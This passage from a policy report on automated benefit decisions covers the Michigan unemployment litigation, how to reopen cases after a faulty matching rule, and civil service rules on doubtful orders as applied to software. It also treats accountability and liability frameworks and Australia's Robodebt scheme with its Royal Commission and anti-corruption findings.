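Cahoo, Mendyk and others had less success in the federal courts against individual officials. Officials have qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. In 2019 a federal appeals court let the claim proceed. It relied on *Goldberg* and saw no reason to treat a computer's sudden termination of benefits differently from an official's. In June 2023, however, the same court granted immunity to the agency's former director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, and its policy head, Stephen Geskey (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). By then a judge had refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected, so only four plaintiffs remained. None of them had lost current payments. The agency had sent each of them notices about past benefits,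 with a right to appeal, and collected the money months or years later. The court found that no earlier case had clearly established that this was unlawful.

The court did not decide whether the notices were constitutional. The law is therefore less settled for an agency that recovers old payments than for one that stops current ones, even though seizing people's wages can leave them just as short of rent.

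The plaintiffs also sued two of the suppliers. FAST Enterprises had configured the software and the letter templates, and CSG had managed the project. Both argued that the agency alone controlled the rules. The trial court, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, found enough evidence of a causal link for the case against them to continue, and those claims were still pending in June 2023. In its 2021 ruling, the court also recorded Geskey's testimony that he had advised against the fraud decision rules and that nobody had acted on his advice.

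The different outcomes support the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) that rules on AI will depend heavily on whether people can enforce them through class actions. The state settled with a class, whereas four individuals lost their claims against the officials on facts particular to them. But damages after eight years are a poor substitute for prompt correction, and during the pandemic the agency again ordered people to repay benefits before it had resolved their protests and appeals. The State of Michigan's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) describes a $55 million fund for the people affected. The state's *New date set for final hearing in pandemic era class action* (2025) puts their number at more than 23,000 and the average award at just over $1,400.

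### From one successful challenge to all the others

Michigan reopened its cases only after litigation and pressure from the federal government and a member of Congress. An office can plan ahead for how it would reopen cases, starting with how it records the challenges it loses.

Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) point out that challenges can reveal systemic errors, but a file that records only "objection upheld" doesn't show what went wrong. For each successful challenge, the housing office should record which version of which rule produced the result and what caused the error: another person's data, a fact the program left out, a rule that departs from the statute, an official's mistake, or new evidence. It should record the same details for cases it concedes before a hearing. Otherwise it could pay everyone who complains about the matching rule without ever having to examine the rule.

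Next, the office needs to decide beforehand what will oblige someone to investigate. A program with fixed rules treats identical inputs identically, so one case in which the program itself clearly went wrong is enough. When the cause is uncertain, it helps to count successful challenges. Suppose reviewers record "another person's data" without knowing whether the program or a typist mixed up the records, and typing errors alone lead to about one such successful challenge a quarter. If the matching fault adds seven a year, as in the earlier calculation (7 per cent of the 100 people affected), the average rises from 1 to 2.75 a quarter.

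If such challenges arrive independently at an average rate of λ a quarter, the probability of exactly *k* in one quarter is

e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!

This formula, the Poisson distribution, shows what different triggers would achieve.

| Challenges that trigger an investigation | Chance of a false alarm in a quarter without the fault | Chance of catching the fault in a quarter | Chance of catching it within a year |
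|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 76% | more than 99% |
| 3 | 8% | 52% | 95% |
| 4 | 2% | 30% | 76% |

A trigger of two challenges leads to about one needless investigation a year. If that investigation takes an analyst two days, it is worthwhile, because the fault harms another 25 people every quarter. If the people affected rarely complain, no trigger based on challenges will work well, and the office will still need random checks.

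Once an investigation gives good reason to suspect a rule, the office should stop relying on it while the inquiry continues. Waiting for certainty would save the office money only by shifting the cost to other people. The office can keep the program running and send only the claims with a double match to caseworkers, which comes to 1,000 a year, or about 20 a week. It should also pause the collection of any debts that rest on the rule.

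The office then has to find everyone the fault has already affected, by searching for cases with the same cause rather than relying on complaints. The matching rule has been running for three years, so there are about 3,000 double matches and perhaps 300 wrongly joined claims. Checking all 3,000 matches at twelve minutes each takes 600 hours. A reviewer who spots 80 per cent of the errors would find 240, and a second, independent check with the same success rate would find 48 of the remaining 60. Reviewers should get the addresses and employers from the tax office themselves. If they instead write to all 3,000 people and close the files of those who do not reply, they will repeat Michigan's mistake of treating silence as an answer.

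The program's other fault, counting child maintenance twice, is easier to correct although it affects 5,000 people a year. The program has stored the wages and maintenance for each claim, so analysts can correct the formula and recalculate every decision overnight. The work of correcting an error depends much more on whether the office already holds the right data than on how many people the error affects.

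Expired deadlines are the main legal obstacle to correcting past decisions. Governments have an interest in treating old decisions as final, because they cannot budget if every past refusal can be reopened. German social law nevertheless requires authorities to withdraw decisions that wrongly denied a benefit, even after the deadline for objecting, and generally to pay up to four years of arrears. British officials can correct their own errors at any time, but if a court finds that the department has misread the law, a statute limits what other claimants can recover for the period before the judgment. This limit protects the budget at the expense of people who trusted the department's reading. The argument for finality is weaker still when the fault is in the office's own software, because the claimant had no realistic way to discover it in time.

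Finally, the office should pay without waiting for claims. It knows who the people are, what it owes them and, usually, their bank details. If it instead invited the 288 people found by the two checks to apply and 30 per cent did so, 202 would not get their money. The office should also withdraw any fraud marker it has passed to other agencies, and make sure that a lump sum of arrears does not cause anyone to lose another benefit. People will still have to claim for losses the office cannot see, such as a late fee on the rent or the cost of a move, so the letter announcing the payment should explain how to do so.

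An agency that has promised to correct a system still has to carry out the correction. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 prominent disputes over AI systems and found that institutions often denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted challenges or made concessions to gain time. Successes were often partial or reversible. The study chose well-documented conflicts, which may be worse than ordinary complaints, but its advice to treat implementation as a separate stage is sound. Before the housing office switches the matching rule back on, it should run the new version on the old claims, including Novak's and that of the woman who shares her name, and have someone outside the team that wrote the rule check the results.

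## What an official should do when the system's instruction looks wrong

A caseworker may suspect that the program is wrong before a refusal goes out. Suppose the housing office now gives its caseworkers the wage slips. Anna Novak's slips show a single employer and €1,100 a month, but the program recommends refusal based on an income of €2,500. Her caseworker can reject the recommendation, but that won't stop the program from making the same mistake with someone else. He also can't tell whether the error is in the program, the register or the slips. Civil service law has long set out what officials should do when they doubt a superior's order, so it is a sensible place to start.

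### Doubtful orders from a superior

In Germany, the Civil Service Status Act makes state and municipal civil servants personally responsible for the lawfulness of what they do. Under section 36, reproduced in Landesschulamt Sachsen-Anhalt's *Beamtenstatusgesetz*, civil servants who doubt that an order is lawful must tell their superior without delay. If the superior upholds the order and the doubt remains, they must take it to the next superior up. If that superior confirms the order, they must carry it out but are relieved of responsibility for it. They can ask for the confirmation in writing.

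Confirmation does not relieve the official of responsibility for conduct that violates human dignity, or for a criminal or regulatory offence that the official could recognise as one. In an emergency, when nobody can reach the higher superior in time, the official must act at once and has the same relief from responsibility. The procedure lets the official warn the superior before the harm occurs, and protects an official who has spoken up from blame for what someone else insisted on.

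Austrian civil servants may refuse an order only if it comes from someone without competence to give it or if following it would break criminal law. If they think it unlawful for another reason, they must say so before following it, unless the matter cannot wait. The superior then has to give the order in writing, or it counts as withdrawn. *TE Vwgh Erkenntnis 2018/11/20 Ro 2018/12/0016* (2018), a decision of Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, concerned a police officer whose superior had ended his posting at a border crossing and told him not to go on outside duty alone. The officer complied, then asked for a formal ruling on the instructions. A lower court thought he could still object because he had to follow them every day. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof disagreed. It compared the objection to an early-warning system and held that, as a rule, an official can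 object only before first following the order.

French law imposes only a narrow duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, and it also keeps superiors responsible. A leaflet from the trade union Solidaires FP (2024) quotes an article of the civil service code under which subordinates' responsibility does not reduce their superior's. An official's place in the hierarchy does not excuse everything, either. A case-law digest from the Ministère de la Fonction publique (2020) describes the Conseil d'État's 2002 ruling on Maurice Papon, who as a senior official in Bordeaux had actively helped to arrest and intern Jews before their deportation. The court held that such grave conduct was his personal fault, but it made the state pay half the damages because the administration had also been at fault.

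US federal law gives officials more room to refuse. In 1989 Congress rejected the maxim "obey first, grieve later" and protected employees who refuse an order that would require them to break the law. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Follow the Rules Act* (2017) describes why this protection did not cover Timothy Rainey, a State Department official. Rainey said he had lost his contracting duties because he refused to tell a contractor to rehire a subcontractor, which he believed would violate procurement regulations. He lost his case because the courts read "law" as covering only statutes. In 2017 Congress extended the protection to orders that would violate rules or regulations, in an act that passed unanimously, according to Brookings' *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders*.

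The American text protects employees who report what they "reasonably believe" to be a violation, but its clause on refusing orders does not include those words. An official who refuses in good faith but is wrong about the law may therefore have less protection than one who obeys and files a report.

### When the order comes from software

These rules all assume a person at the other end who can listen, think again and take responsibility. If the caseworker runs Novak's claim a second time, the program will again find two records and add the incomes. The second result does not confirm the first, because nobody has reconsidered the claim.

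He can go to his section head, and if she tells him to follow the program, her answer is an order, so the German procedure applies. But she knows no more about the matching rule than he does, and that procedure sends his doubts up through the housing office, while the people who can correct the rule work at the tax authority. The Austrian timing doesn't suit software either. A caseworker may notice a faulty rule only after following it in fifty cases, so he should be able to object at any time.

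How far an official should defer to the system also depends on whether its output counts as a superior's order, a colleague's advice or a reading from a tool.

The system's instruction is not an order under the Austrian statute, because an order must come from a superior, defined as an office-holder charged with supervising the official. Treating it as an order anyway would be the worst arrangement for the caseworker, because he would have to obey and no one could confirm the order and relieve him of responsibility.

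Decision support is better described as advice than as an instruction. The caseworker considers it, may depart from it and remains responsible for the result. But it differs from a colleague's advice. He could ask a colleague what she had looked at and whether she had considered that the record might belong to someone else with the same name. If she had made a mistake, it would affect only the few files she had handled, and she would probably be more careful afterwards.

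The comparison with a tool fits the figure of €2,500 rather well. A food inspector who distrusts a set of scales weighs the goods again on another set and reports the first set. The inspector's office takes the faulty scales out of use and considers which earlier weighings to repeat. But unlike scales, a program that counts child maintenance as income applies the law, because someone decided what "income" in the statute means and wrote that meaning into the code.

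It therefore makes most sense for the caseworker to consider each part of the output separately. He should treat the income figure as a measurement and check it against the wage slips. The program's definition of "income" is an instruction from whoever approved it, much like a ministry's circular, so he should raise any objection with that person. If the program also recommends how to decide a hardship claim, that recommendation is advice, and he must decide the claim himself.

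### When the law leaves the official a choice

Under the public law rule that applies to the hardship claim, an authority with discretion may adopt guidance on how to use it but may not treat that guidance as binding in every case. Lawyers call a breach of this rule fettering discretion. In Australia, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises agencies on preparing bills, warns that Senate committees will examine whether an automated system could fetter discretion by inflexibly applying fixed criteria to decisions that someone should make on the merits of each case.

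For example, a tenant earns €1,830, slightly over the limit, and has cut her hours to care for a dying parent. The statute allows benefit in cases of hardship. Under the office's guidance, which the program applies, hardship requires medical bills above €200 a month, and hers are €120. The guidance is useful because it helps caseworkers treat similar tenants alike. But if the caseworker refuses her only because the program recommended it, he has not used the discretion the law gave him, and a court could set the refusal aside even if it was a reasonable outcome. He should consider whether anything in her situation justifies a different decision and write down why he followed or departed from the guidance.

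An earlier version of the Australian note suggested that agencies might need procedures listing circumstances in which the usual decision-maker would always decide a particular way. The March 2026 version omits this suggestion. Such a list works for facts that have one right answer, but for judgments about hardship it comes close to the fetter on discretion that the committees look for.

The rule does nothing for Novak, whose caseworker needs only to establish what she earns.

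### A power to replace the computer's decision

If the program has already issued a decision, someone needs legal power to replace it. Australian drafters provide for this in the statute that authorises the automation. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2025), the statute must nominate a person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility for the decision, and it typically treats the computer's decision as that person's own. Whoever may arrange for the system's use should also be able to substitute their own decision if satisfied that the computer's was not "the correct or preferable one". The current version of the note no longer sets out this power and refers drafters to the Attorney-General's Department for the latest requirements, though it still includes a question for them about how substituted decisions will fit with ordinary review.

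The substitution power partly solves the caseworker's problem because it lets a person take over the decision. But that person is usually a minister or the head of a department, who will not read Novak's file. The 2025 note told drafters to consider whether the holder of the power should have a duty to consider using it, on request or otherwise. In a system that makes decisions in bulk, this duty matters at least as much as the power, because without it a request can go unanswered for months. A housing office could let caseworkers replace individual decisions and reserve the power to suspend the program for someone senior.

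Critics say that some newer Australian systems give people less power to correct a wrong decision. *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026), by the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney, describes tools in aged care and disability support that people have little capacity to override. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) adds that a reviewer, even at the independent tribunal, can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. If so, a reviewer who is sure the system is wrong cannot replace its decision. Santow and Sacher (2026) criticise a disability support bill for allowing automated decisions with few safeguards.

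Kate Chaney has introduced a bill that would require human oversight and review rights across federal services (The Medical Republic, *No more Robodebt*). In September 2026 the government seemed unlikely to support the bill, because it was still consulting on its own framework (Kate Chaney, *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care*, 2026).

Slides in NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025) list duties under the IT law of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein to name a contact person for the use of AI, make every decision traceable to an employee, and keep AI-based decisions open to change. At the law's higher levels of automation, the person affected can complain free of charge, and a human must review the decision within a month. If the complaint succeeds, the decision is treated as never having reached that person, and a human must issue the new one.

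### Why the nearest person gets the blame

Making every decision traceable to an employee can expose employees to blame for decisions they had little control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the nearest human operator when a system fails, even if the operator barely controlled it. The operator's role resembles that of a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator absorbs blame and protects the technology's reputation.

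One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which was full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made a serious mistake, but they were relying on the information the designers had given them, much as the first caseworker relied on one figure on his screen when he confirmed Novak's refusal.

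A person can also remain responsible for a task after software has taken over control of it. Elish points out that American aviation rules have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although software now does much of the flying. A caseworker whose name still appears on every letter is in a similar position.

Elish's evidence comes from a few well-known accidents and concerns public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators could not tell that it had malfunctioned, the facts came out slowly, and the blame went to the manufacturer. Errors in benefit systems also tend to come out slowly, and the lawsuits in Michigan named the agency's director and its policy head. A caseworker may therefore be more at risk of blame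 from his own managers than from the newspapers.

His managers can more easily see a wrong override than a wrong confirmation. If he overrides the program and is mistaken, the file shows that he departed from the recommendation. If he confirms a wrong refusal, he did what everyone else does. Let *p* be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *B* the penalty he expects for a wrong override and *A* the penalty he expects for a wrong confirmation. If he thinks only of himself, he will override when

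*p* > *B* / (*A* + *B*)

If an official would be penalised nine times as heavily for a wrong override as for a wrong confirmation, it is in his interest to override only when he is more than 90 per cent sure that the system is wrong. If a wrong refusal does €600 of harm to a tenant and a wrong award costs the public €300, the office should want him to override a refusal as soon as the chance that it is wrong exceeds one in three. When he puts that chance between one in three and 90 per cent, he has a personal reason to send out a refusal that the office should want him to stop.

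The office can reduce the penalty for honest mistakes, and it can also let the official pause a case to make inquiries before confirming or overriding the system's instruction. Suppose an inquiry costs €30 in staff time and delay. If it settles the matter, it is cheaper than confirming or overriding immediately whenever the chance that the instruction is wrong is between 5 and 90 per cent. Most real doubts fall within that range, so the office should make it easy to pause a case.

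### A procedure for doubts

The person he asks should be a named official who can suspend the program or take a group of claims out of it. This official, here called the system owner, works at the housing office. A shared mailbox won't do, because no one in particular has to answer it.

| Step | In Novak's case | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the case | He holds back the refusal and tells Novak that the office is checking her income | Caseworker |
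| Record the doubt | He notes the program's €2,500, the €1,100 on the slips and his guess that one record belongs to someone else | Caseworker |
| Send it to a named person | She has two working days to confirm the recommendation with reasons or withdraw it | System owner |
| Decide without the program if time requires | The rent is due tomorrow, so he grants the claim on the wage slips | Caseworker, or the section head if he lacks the authority |
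| Deal with the cause | She sends claims with a double match to caseworkers and asks the tax authority to change the rule | System owner for the program's use; a named analyst at the tax authority for the rule |
| Report back | She tells him and his colleagues what was wrong and what has changed | System owner |

The office could borrow its deadline rule from Austria. If the system owner does not confirm the recommendation in writing within two days, it counts as withdrawn and the caseworker decides on the evidence available.

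If the system owner confirms the instruction, responsibility should pass to her, as it passes to the superior in Germany. Better still, she should sign the refusal herself, so that Novak's letter carries the name of the person who insisted on it. A busy system owner might confirm everything to clear her queue. The office should therefore require her to say what evidence she checked, and it should count how many of her confirmations reviewers or tribunals later reverse.

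Under the German rule, an official carries out a doubtful order before the doubt is resolved if delay would be dangerous. But for a tenant who may miss her rent, the danger lies in carrying out the refusal. Pausing can also be dangerous. If a program flags a woman as at high risk of violence and the police officer doubts it, waiting two days could be disastrous, so the officer should protect her in the meantime. While a doubt remains, officials should choose the course that does the least harm if it proves wrong and is easiest to undo.

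The system owner cannot change the matching rule, because it belongs to the tax authority. If the named analyst there does not act, the system owner should take the matter to the head of the housing office, who is responsible for the office continuing to rely on the register. The agreement between the two authorities should set a deadline for the analyst's answer. In Michigan, a mandatory written reply would at least have shown who decided to ignore the policy head's reported advice against the fraud rules.

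Where the program refuses claims automatically, no caseworker sees them before the decision. The first person to doubt a decision may be the official who handles an objection, or someone answering the telephone line who hears the same complaint three times in a week. They should be able to use the same route, and the pause then applies to any action the decision has started, such as the recovery of a debt.

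Handling referrals is manageable if doubts are fairly rare. If caseworkers pause one in 200 of the year's 100,000 claims, the system owner receives 500 referrals, about ten a week. At twenty minutes each, they take her a little over three hours a week. If caseworkers pause one claim in 20, handling the referrals becomes a full-time job, and the office should ask whether the program is fit for use.

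Very few referrals would be a worse sign if tests with planted errors showed that the program's mistakes were getting through. Caseworkers may not have noticed them, or may have learned that raising a doubt brings trouble or no reply. The office should therefore protect anyone who raises a doubt on reasonable grounds, even if the program turns out to have been right, and leave paused cases out of its productivity figures.

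## Settling who answers for a wrong automated decision

Suppose the system owner confirms Anna Novak's refusal, signs the letter and turns out to be wrong. Novak wins her objection two months later, but by then her landlord has charged her a €60 late fee. The system owner relied on a rule that analysts at the tax authority wrote three years ago. A lawyer cleared the program, the head of the housing office approved it, and the minister had promised parliament the savings. Each of these people can say that somebody else is responsible and be partly right.

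### Four questions about one refusal

In 2007 Mark Bovens, who co-wrote the study of the Dutch student grants office, gave a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an ombudsman or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A department that publishes a description of its algorithm has explained something but is not yet accountable in this sense, because nobody has questioned or judged it.

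The definition assumes that the forum knows whom to question. It often doesn't, as the American political theorist Dennis Thompson explained in 1980, because so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to tell who is morally responsible for it. He called this the problem of many hands. Blaming whoever is at the top ignores what that person could have known, while nobody has much reason to act differently next time if everyone is blamed equally. Thompson wanted to judge people by their own contribution, and he rejected the excuse that somebody else would have done the same.

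Much of the confusion goes away if the newspaper's question becomes four:

1. Who must correct the decision?
2. Who pays for the harm?
3. Who explains it in public?
4. Who is at fault?

Correcting a decision takes power over the file or the program, and paying for harm takes a budget. A minister can owe parliament an explanation for something she could not have prevented. Only fault depends on what a particular person knew and chose. The housing office might therefore owe Novak €60 even if every official acted reasonably. An office confuses fault with the duties to pay and to correct if it waits to find a culprit before it pays, or treats the lack of a culprit as proof that nothing needs correcting.

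### The candidates

The caseworker can do little more than correct the decision in front of him. He is at fault if he ignored evidence he had, such as Novak's wage slips, but he should not take the blame for a rule he never saw just because his name is on the letter. The system owner can take a group of claims out of the program, so she answers for how long a known fault keeps harming people.

Lawyers tend to be overlooked in these disputes. A legal adviser has to decide whether the program's rules match the statute, and should give a written opinion on the design the office will actually use. If the design changes, the office needs a new opinion. An adviser is at fault if she keeps quiet because her managers would not welcome the answer, but not if she gives a reasonable opinion that a court later rejects.

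The head of the public body puts the program into use, sets the caseworkers' workload and signs the agreements with other authorities and suppliers. Nobody below him can order or fund a check of three years of decisions. The minister proposes the law and the budget, and explains failures to parliament.

A supplier usually answers only to the body that hired it. Novak has no contract with the company and may not know its name.

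### When the state pays, and when it does not

In most countries, people claim damages from the public body rather than the official, because few officials could afford to pay and fear of personal ruin would make them slow to make decisions. German law makes the state liable in place of an official who intentionally or negligently breached a duty owed to the person concerned. The state can recover the money from the official only if the official acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

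Negligence is hard to prove when a decision is automated. A program cannot be careless, so Novak's lawyer would have to show that whoever wrote, tested or approved the matching rule was careless. She would also lose her claim if she could have prevented the harm by objecting and had no good excuse for not doing so. French administrative courts would not require her to prove carelessness, because in principle they treat an unlawful decision as a fault in itself. She would still have to prove her loss and that the decision caused it.

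English law is the least generous of the three. An unlawful decision does not by itself entitle anyone to damages. The claimant has to prove a recognised wrong such as misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew he was acting unlawfully or was reckless about it. Courts have also been reluctant to hold that benefit officials owe claimants a duty of care. In Michigan, it was not established until 2022 that people falsely accused of fraud by the unemployment agency could claim damages from the state.

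A public body can avoid most of this by voluntarily compensating people for small, predictable losses. If all 288 people the housing office's two checks identified had each paid a €60 late fee, reimbursing them would cost €17,280. Contesting even one claim in court could easily cost more.

### Controllers, providers and deployers

Data protection law may offer Novak an easier claim. Under the GDPR, a controller must keep personal data accurate and be able to show that it follows the rules. Anyone who suffers damage from a breach can claim compensation, and the controller escapes liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The Court of Justice requires actual damage but sets no minimum level of seriousness, so a €60 late fee could be enough.

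The housing office used the wrong income figure, and the tax authority wrote the rule that produced it. If they decided together how the matching would work, they are joint controllers. They must then agree how to divide their duties, but Novak can turn to either, and each is liable to her for the whole loss. The one that pays can recover a share from the other. The two authorities therefore have to work out who did what, and they are much better placed to do so than she is.

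The AI Act divides duties over high-risk systems between the provider, who supplies the system, and the deployer, who uses it. The provider must test the system, manage its risks, document it, build in logging and write instructions for use. The deployer must follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, check that the input data it controls are suitable, and monitor the results. If the system presents a serious risk, the deployer must suspend it and tell the provider. Public bodies must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

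A benefit office that builds its own fraud model is both provider and deployer, and an office that substantially modifies a high-risk system it bought becomes that system's provider. The duties for benefit systems start in December 2027. Deployers must keep logs for at least six months, but many appeals take longer.

The AI Act gives people harmed by AI systems no right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. New EU product liability rules cover software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. They provide compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not help someone who lost a month's housing benefit.

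### What a purchase contract must secure

A supplier's duties come mainly from its contract, so when a public body buys a system, the contract has to secure what the body needs to answer for it. For example, if a company wrote the part of the housing office's program that counts child maintenance twice, its duty to help the office answer for the error would come mainly from their contract.

The office needs access to the system's rules or code, its version history and its test results, and permission to show them to reviewers, auditors and courts. If the system uses a learned model, the office must also be able to run its own test cases on the version that made a disputed decision.

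The office should keep the logs itself, in a format it can read without the company's help, for as long as anyone can reopen a decision. If the law allows four years of arrears, six months of logs are not enough.

The contract should require the company to help with appeals by answering a reviewer's written questions within, say, ten working days and sending an expert to a hearing, and it should set the price for this help. If the contract leaves this out, the office will have to negotiate the price while a tribunal waits.

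The contract should also set deadlines for correcting faults and specify who bears the cost. The office cannot pass on the arrears, because it would have owed parents that benefit anyway. Its own loss is the extra work, any interest and any compensation. If recalculating the decisions and writing to people costs €8 a case, and the fault affected 15,000 cases over three years, the work costs €120,000. If the contract caps the company's liability at one year's fee of €50,000, the office must pay the other €70,000. Accepting a cap may be reasonable, since a company with unlimited liability will charge more, but the head of the office should calculate the possible shortfall before signing.

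### How Robodebt turned a year's wages into a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented example in automated government of the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Its history includes a warning from lawyers, tribunal rulings, an ombudsman's inquiry, two court settlements, a Royal Commission and a corruption investigation.

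The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, devised the scheme in late 2014 to recover overpayments. The scheme averaged the yearly wages in a person's tax records over 26 fortnights, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes. If the average was higher than the income reported for a fortnight on benefit, the department asked the person to prove the report was right. If they could not, or did not reply, it demanded money back.

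Daniel Reid is an invented claimant, and his benefit is a simplified one of A$560 a fortnight. He may earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents. Reid works in a warehouse for half the year, earns A$26,000 and loses the job. He then claims benefit for the other half and truthfully reports that he earns nothing.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights at work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
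|---|---|---|
| Actual wages | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged wages | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None | A$560 |
| Benefit due on actual wages | None | A$560 |
| Benefit due on averaged wages | None claimed | A$110 |

The program concludes that Reid received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights and owes A$5,850. He owes nothing.

Averaging can also produce a false overpayment for someone on benefit all year. A woman who earns A$2,600 in each of two fortnights and nothing in the other 24 averages A$200 a fortnight. That is A$100 over the free amount, so the program calculates an overpayment of A$50 for each of the 24 fortnights in which she earned nothing, or A$1,200 in all, although she reported all her earnings. The average matches every fortnight only if a person's wages never change, which is unusual among people who move in and out of benefits.

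Both could clear themselves with old payslips, but the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year. Compliance officers had previously asked employers and other third parties for the missing details. Some witnesses told the anti-corruption commission that these officers had long used averaging as a last resort when they found nothing. When a person did not reply, the program used averaging without anyone first looking for other evidence.

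*Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. The government eventually had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, an average of about A$2,200 per debt.

### The advice that Cabinet did not see

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefit law and policy. According to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, the department asked for legal advice on the proposal and learned in November 2014 that income averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on to Human Services at the time.

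The objection did reach the minister in a milder form. In February 2015 Human Services sent Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, a briefing that mentioned a need for legislative change. The briefing also projected 866,857 checks and savings of about A$1 billion. Morrison authorised the two departments to develop the idea further.

A week later, on 27 February, Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials that the revised plan would not use averaging. He removed the reference to averaging from the draft Cabinet paper and added that the way of assessing income would not change. The two officials later realised that averaging was still part of the plan, but by then they had accepted that it needed no new law. On 25 March a Cabinet committee approved the scheme, one of 51 proposals in the social services budget, without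 a warning about its legality.

### Warnings that changed nothing

Benefit recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. The minister Bill Shorten later told parliament that from 2016 the tribunal had questioned the legal basis for averaging in a series of decisions (Shorten, in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). The department cancelled or recalculated the debts in those cases but kept using averaging in all the others.

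It could do so because of how the tribunal worked. First-tier rulings on benefits were not published and did not bind the department in other cases. An appeal to the second tier would have made the rulings public, and a further appeal could have produced a binding judgment from the Federal Court, but the government did not appeal. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". Not appealing was an easy way for the department to keep its rule, though it may have looked like accepting the result.

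By the end of 2016 the scheme was drawing heavy public criticism, and in January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an inquiry. According to the Royal Commission, Social Services officials did not mention the 2014 advice at a meeting that month. When the Ombudsman's office asked for legal advice in February, the officials sent the 2014 advice with a new, more favourable opinion and an explanation that the earlier advice had concerned a different proposal. The Royal Commission found that explanation false. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and Human Services, which had paused it for improvements, resumed it.

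The department had also hired the consultants PwC to help with operational problems, and it paid the balance of their fee without receiving the final report. The Royal Commission found that the head of Human Services had told PwC not to deliver the report. The documents that PwC later gave the anti-corruption commission contained no record of that instruction.

### The courts and the Royal Commission

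Only a court case stopped the scheme. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. That November the Federal Court made an order in *Amato v Commonwealth* that the debt in that case was unlawful, and the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. The order rested on the lack of evidence for the debt, because an average could not prove what someone had earned in a given fortnight. The department should have had to prove that people owed the money, but it had required them to show that they didn't.

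A class action, *Prygodicz*, led to A$112 million in compensation in 2021, on top of the refunds. After the Royal Commission produced new evidence, the claimants sought more. The government agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026, nearly seven years after *Amato*. Carney puts the total at A$2.4 billion, including refunds, cancelled debts and legal costs.

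A new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, with a budget of about A$30 million, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The commission reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In her preface, reproduced in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, Holmes criticised how far public servants had gone to please ministers who wanted savings. She was equally dismayed that the institutions meant to check them, including the Ombudsman's office, had been so ineffective.

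### Two findings of corruption out of six

In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In April 2024 the NACC decided not to investigate. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest with one of the six, and Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the decision. A deputy commissioner later examined the six and 33 other witnesses in private hearings. The NACC published the results on 11 March 2026 and summarised them in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026).

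| Person referred | What the Royal Commission found | What the anti-corruption commission found |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Failed to ensure that Cabinet knew about averaging | Serious corrupt conduct: misled Social Services officials in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson, senior official, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct: misled the Ombudsman in 2017 |
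| Another senior official, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Chief lawyer, Human Services | Withheld legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Head of Human Services | Took part in misleading Cabinet and kept the illegality from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, minister | Allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking an obvious question | No corrupt conduct |

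The Royal Commission thought Morrison should have asked why Social Services had dropped its view that the scheme needed new legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission disagreed. It reasoned that departments often changed their minds while developing a proposal, and that ministers treated the final Cabinet paper as a guarantee from department heads that they had settled such issues. Morrison was not a lawyer and had 51 proposals to deal with. The Anti-Corruption Commission thought that if he had asked, officials would probably have told him they now understood better how the scheme complied with the law.

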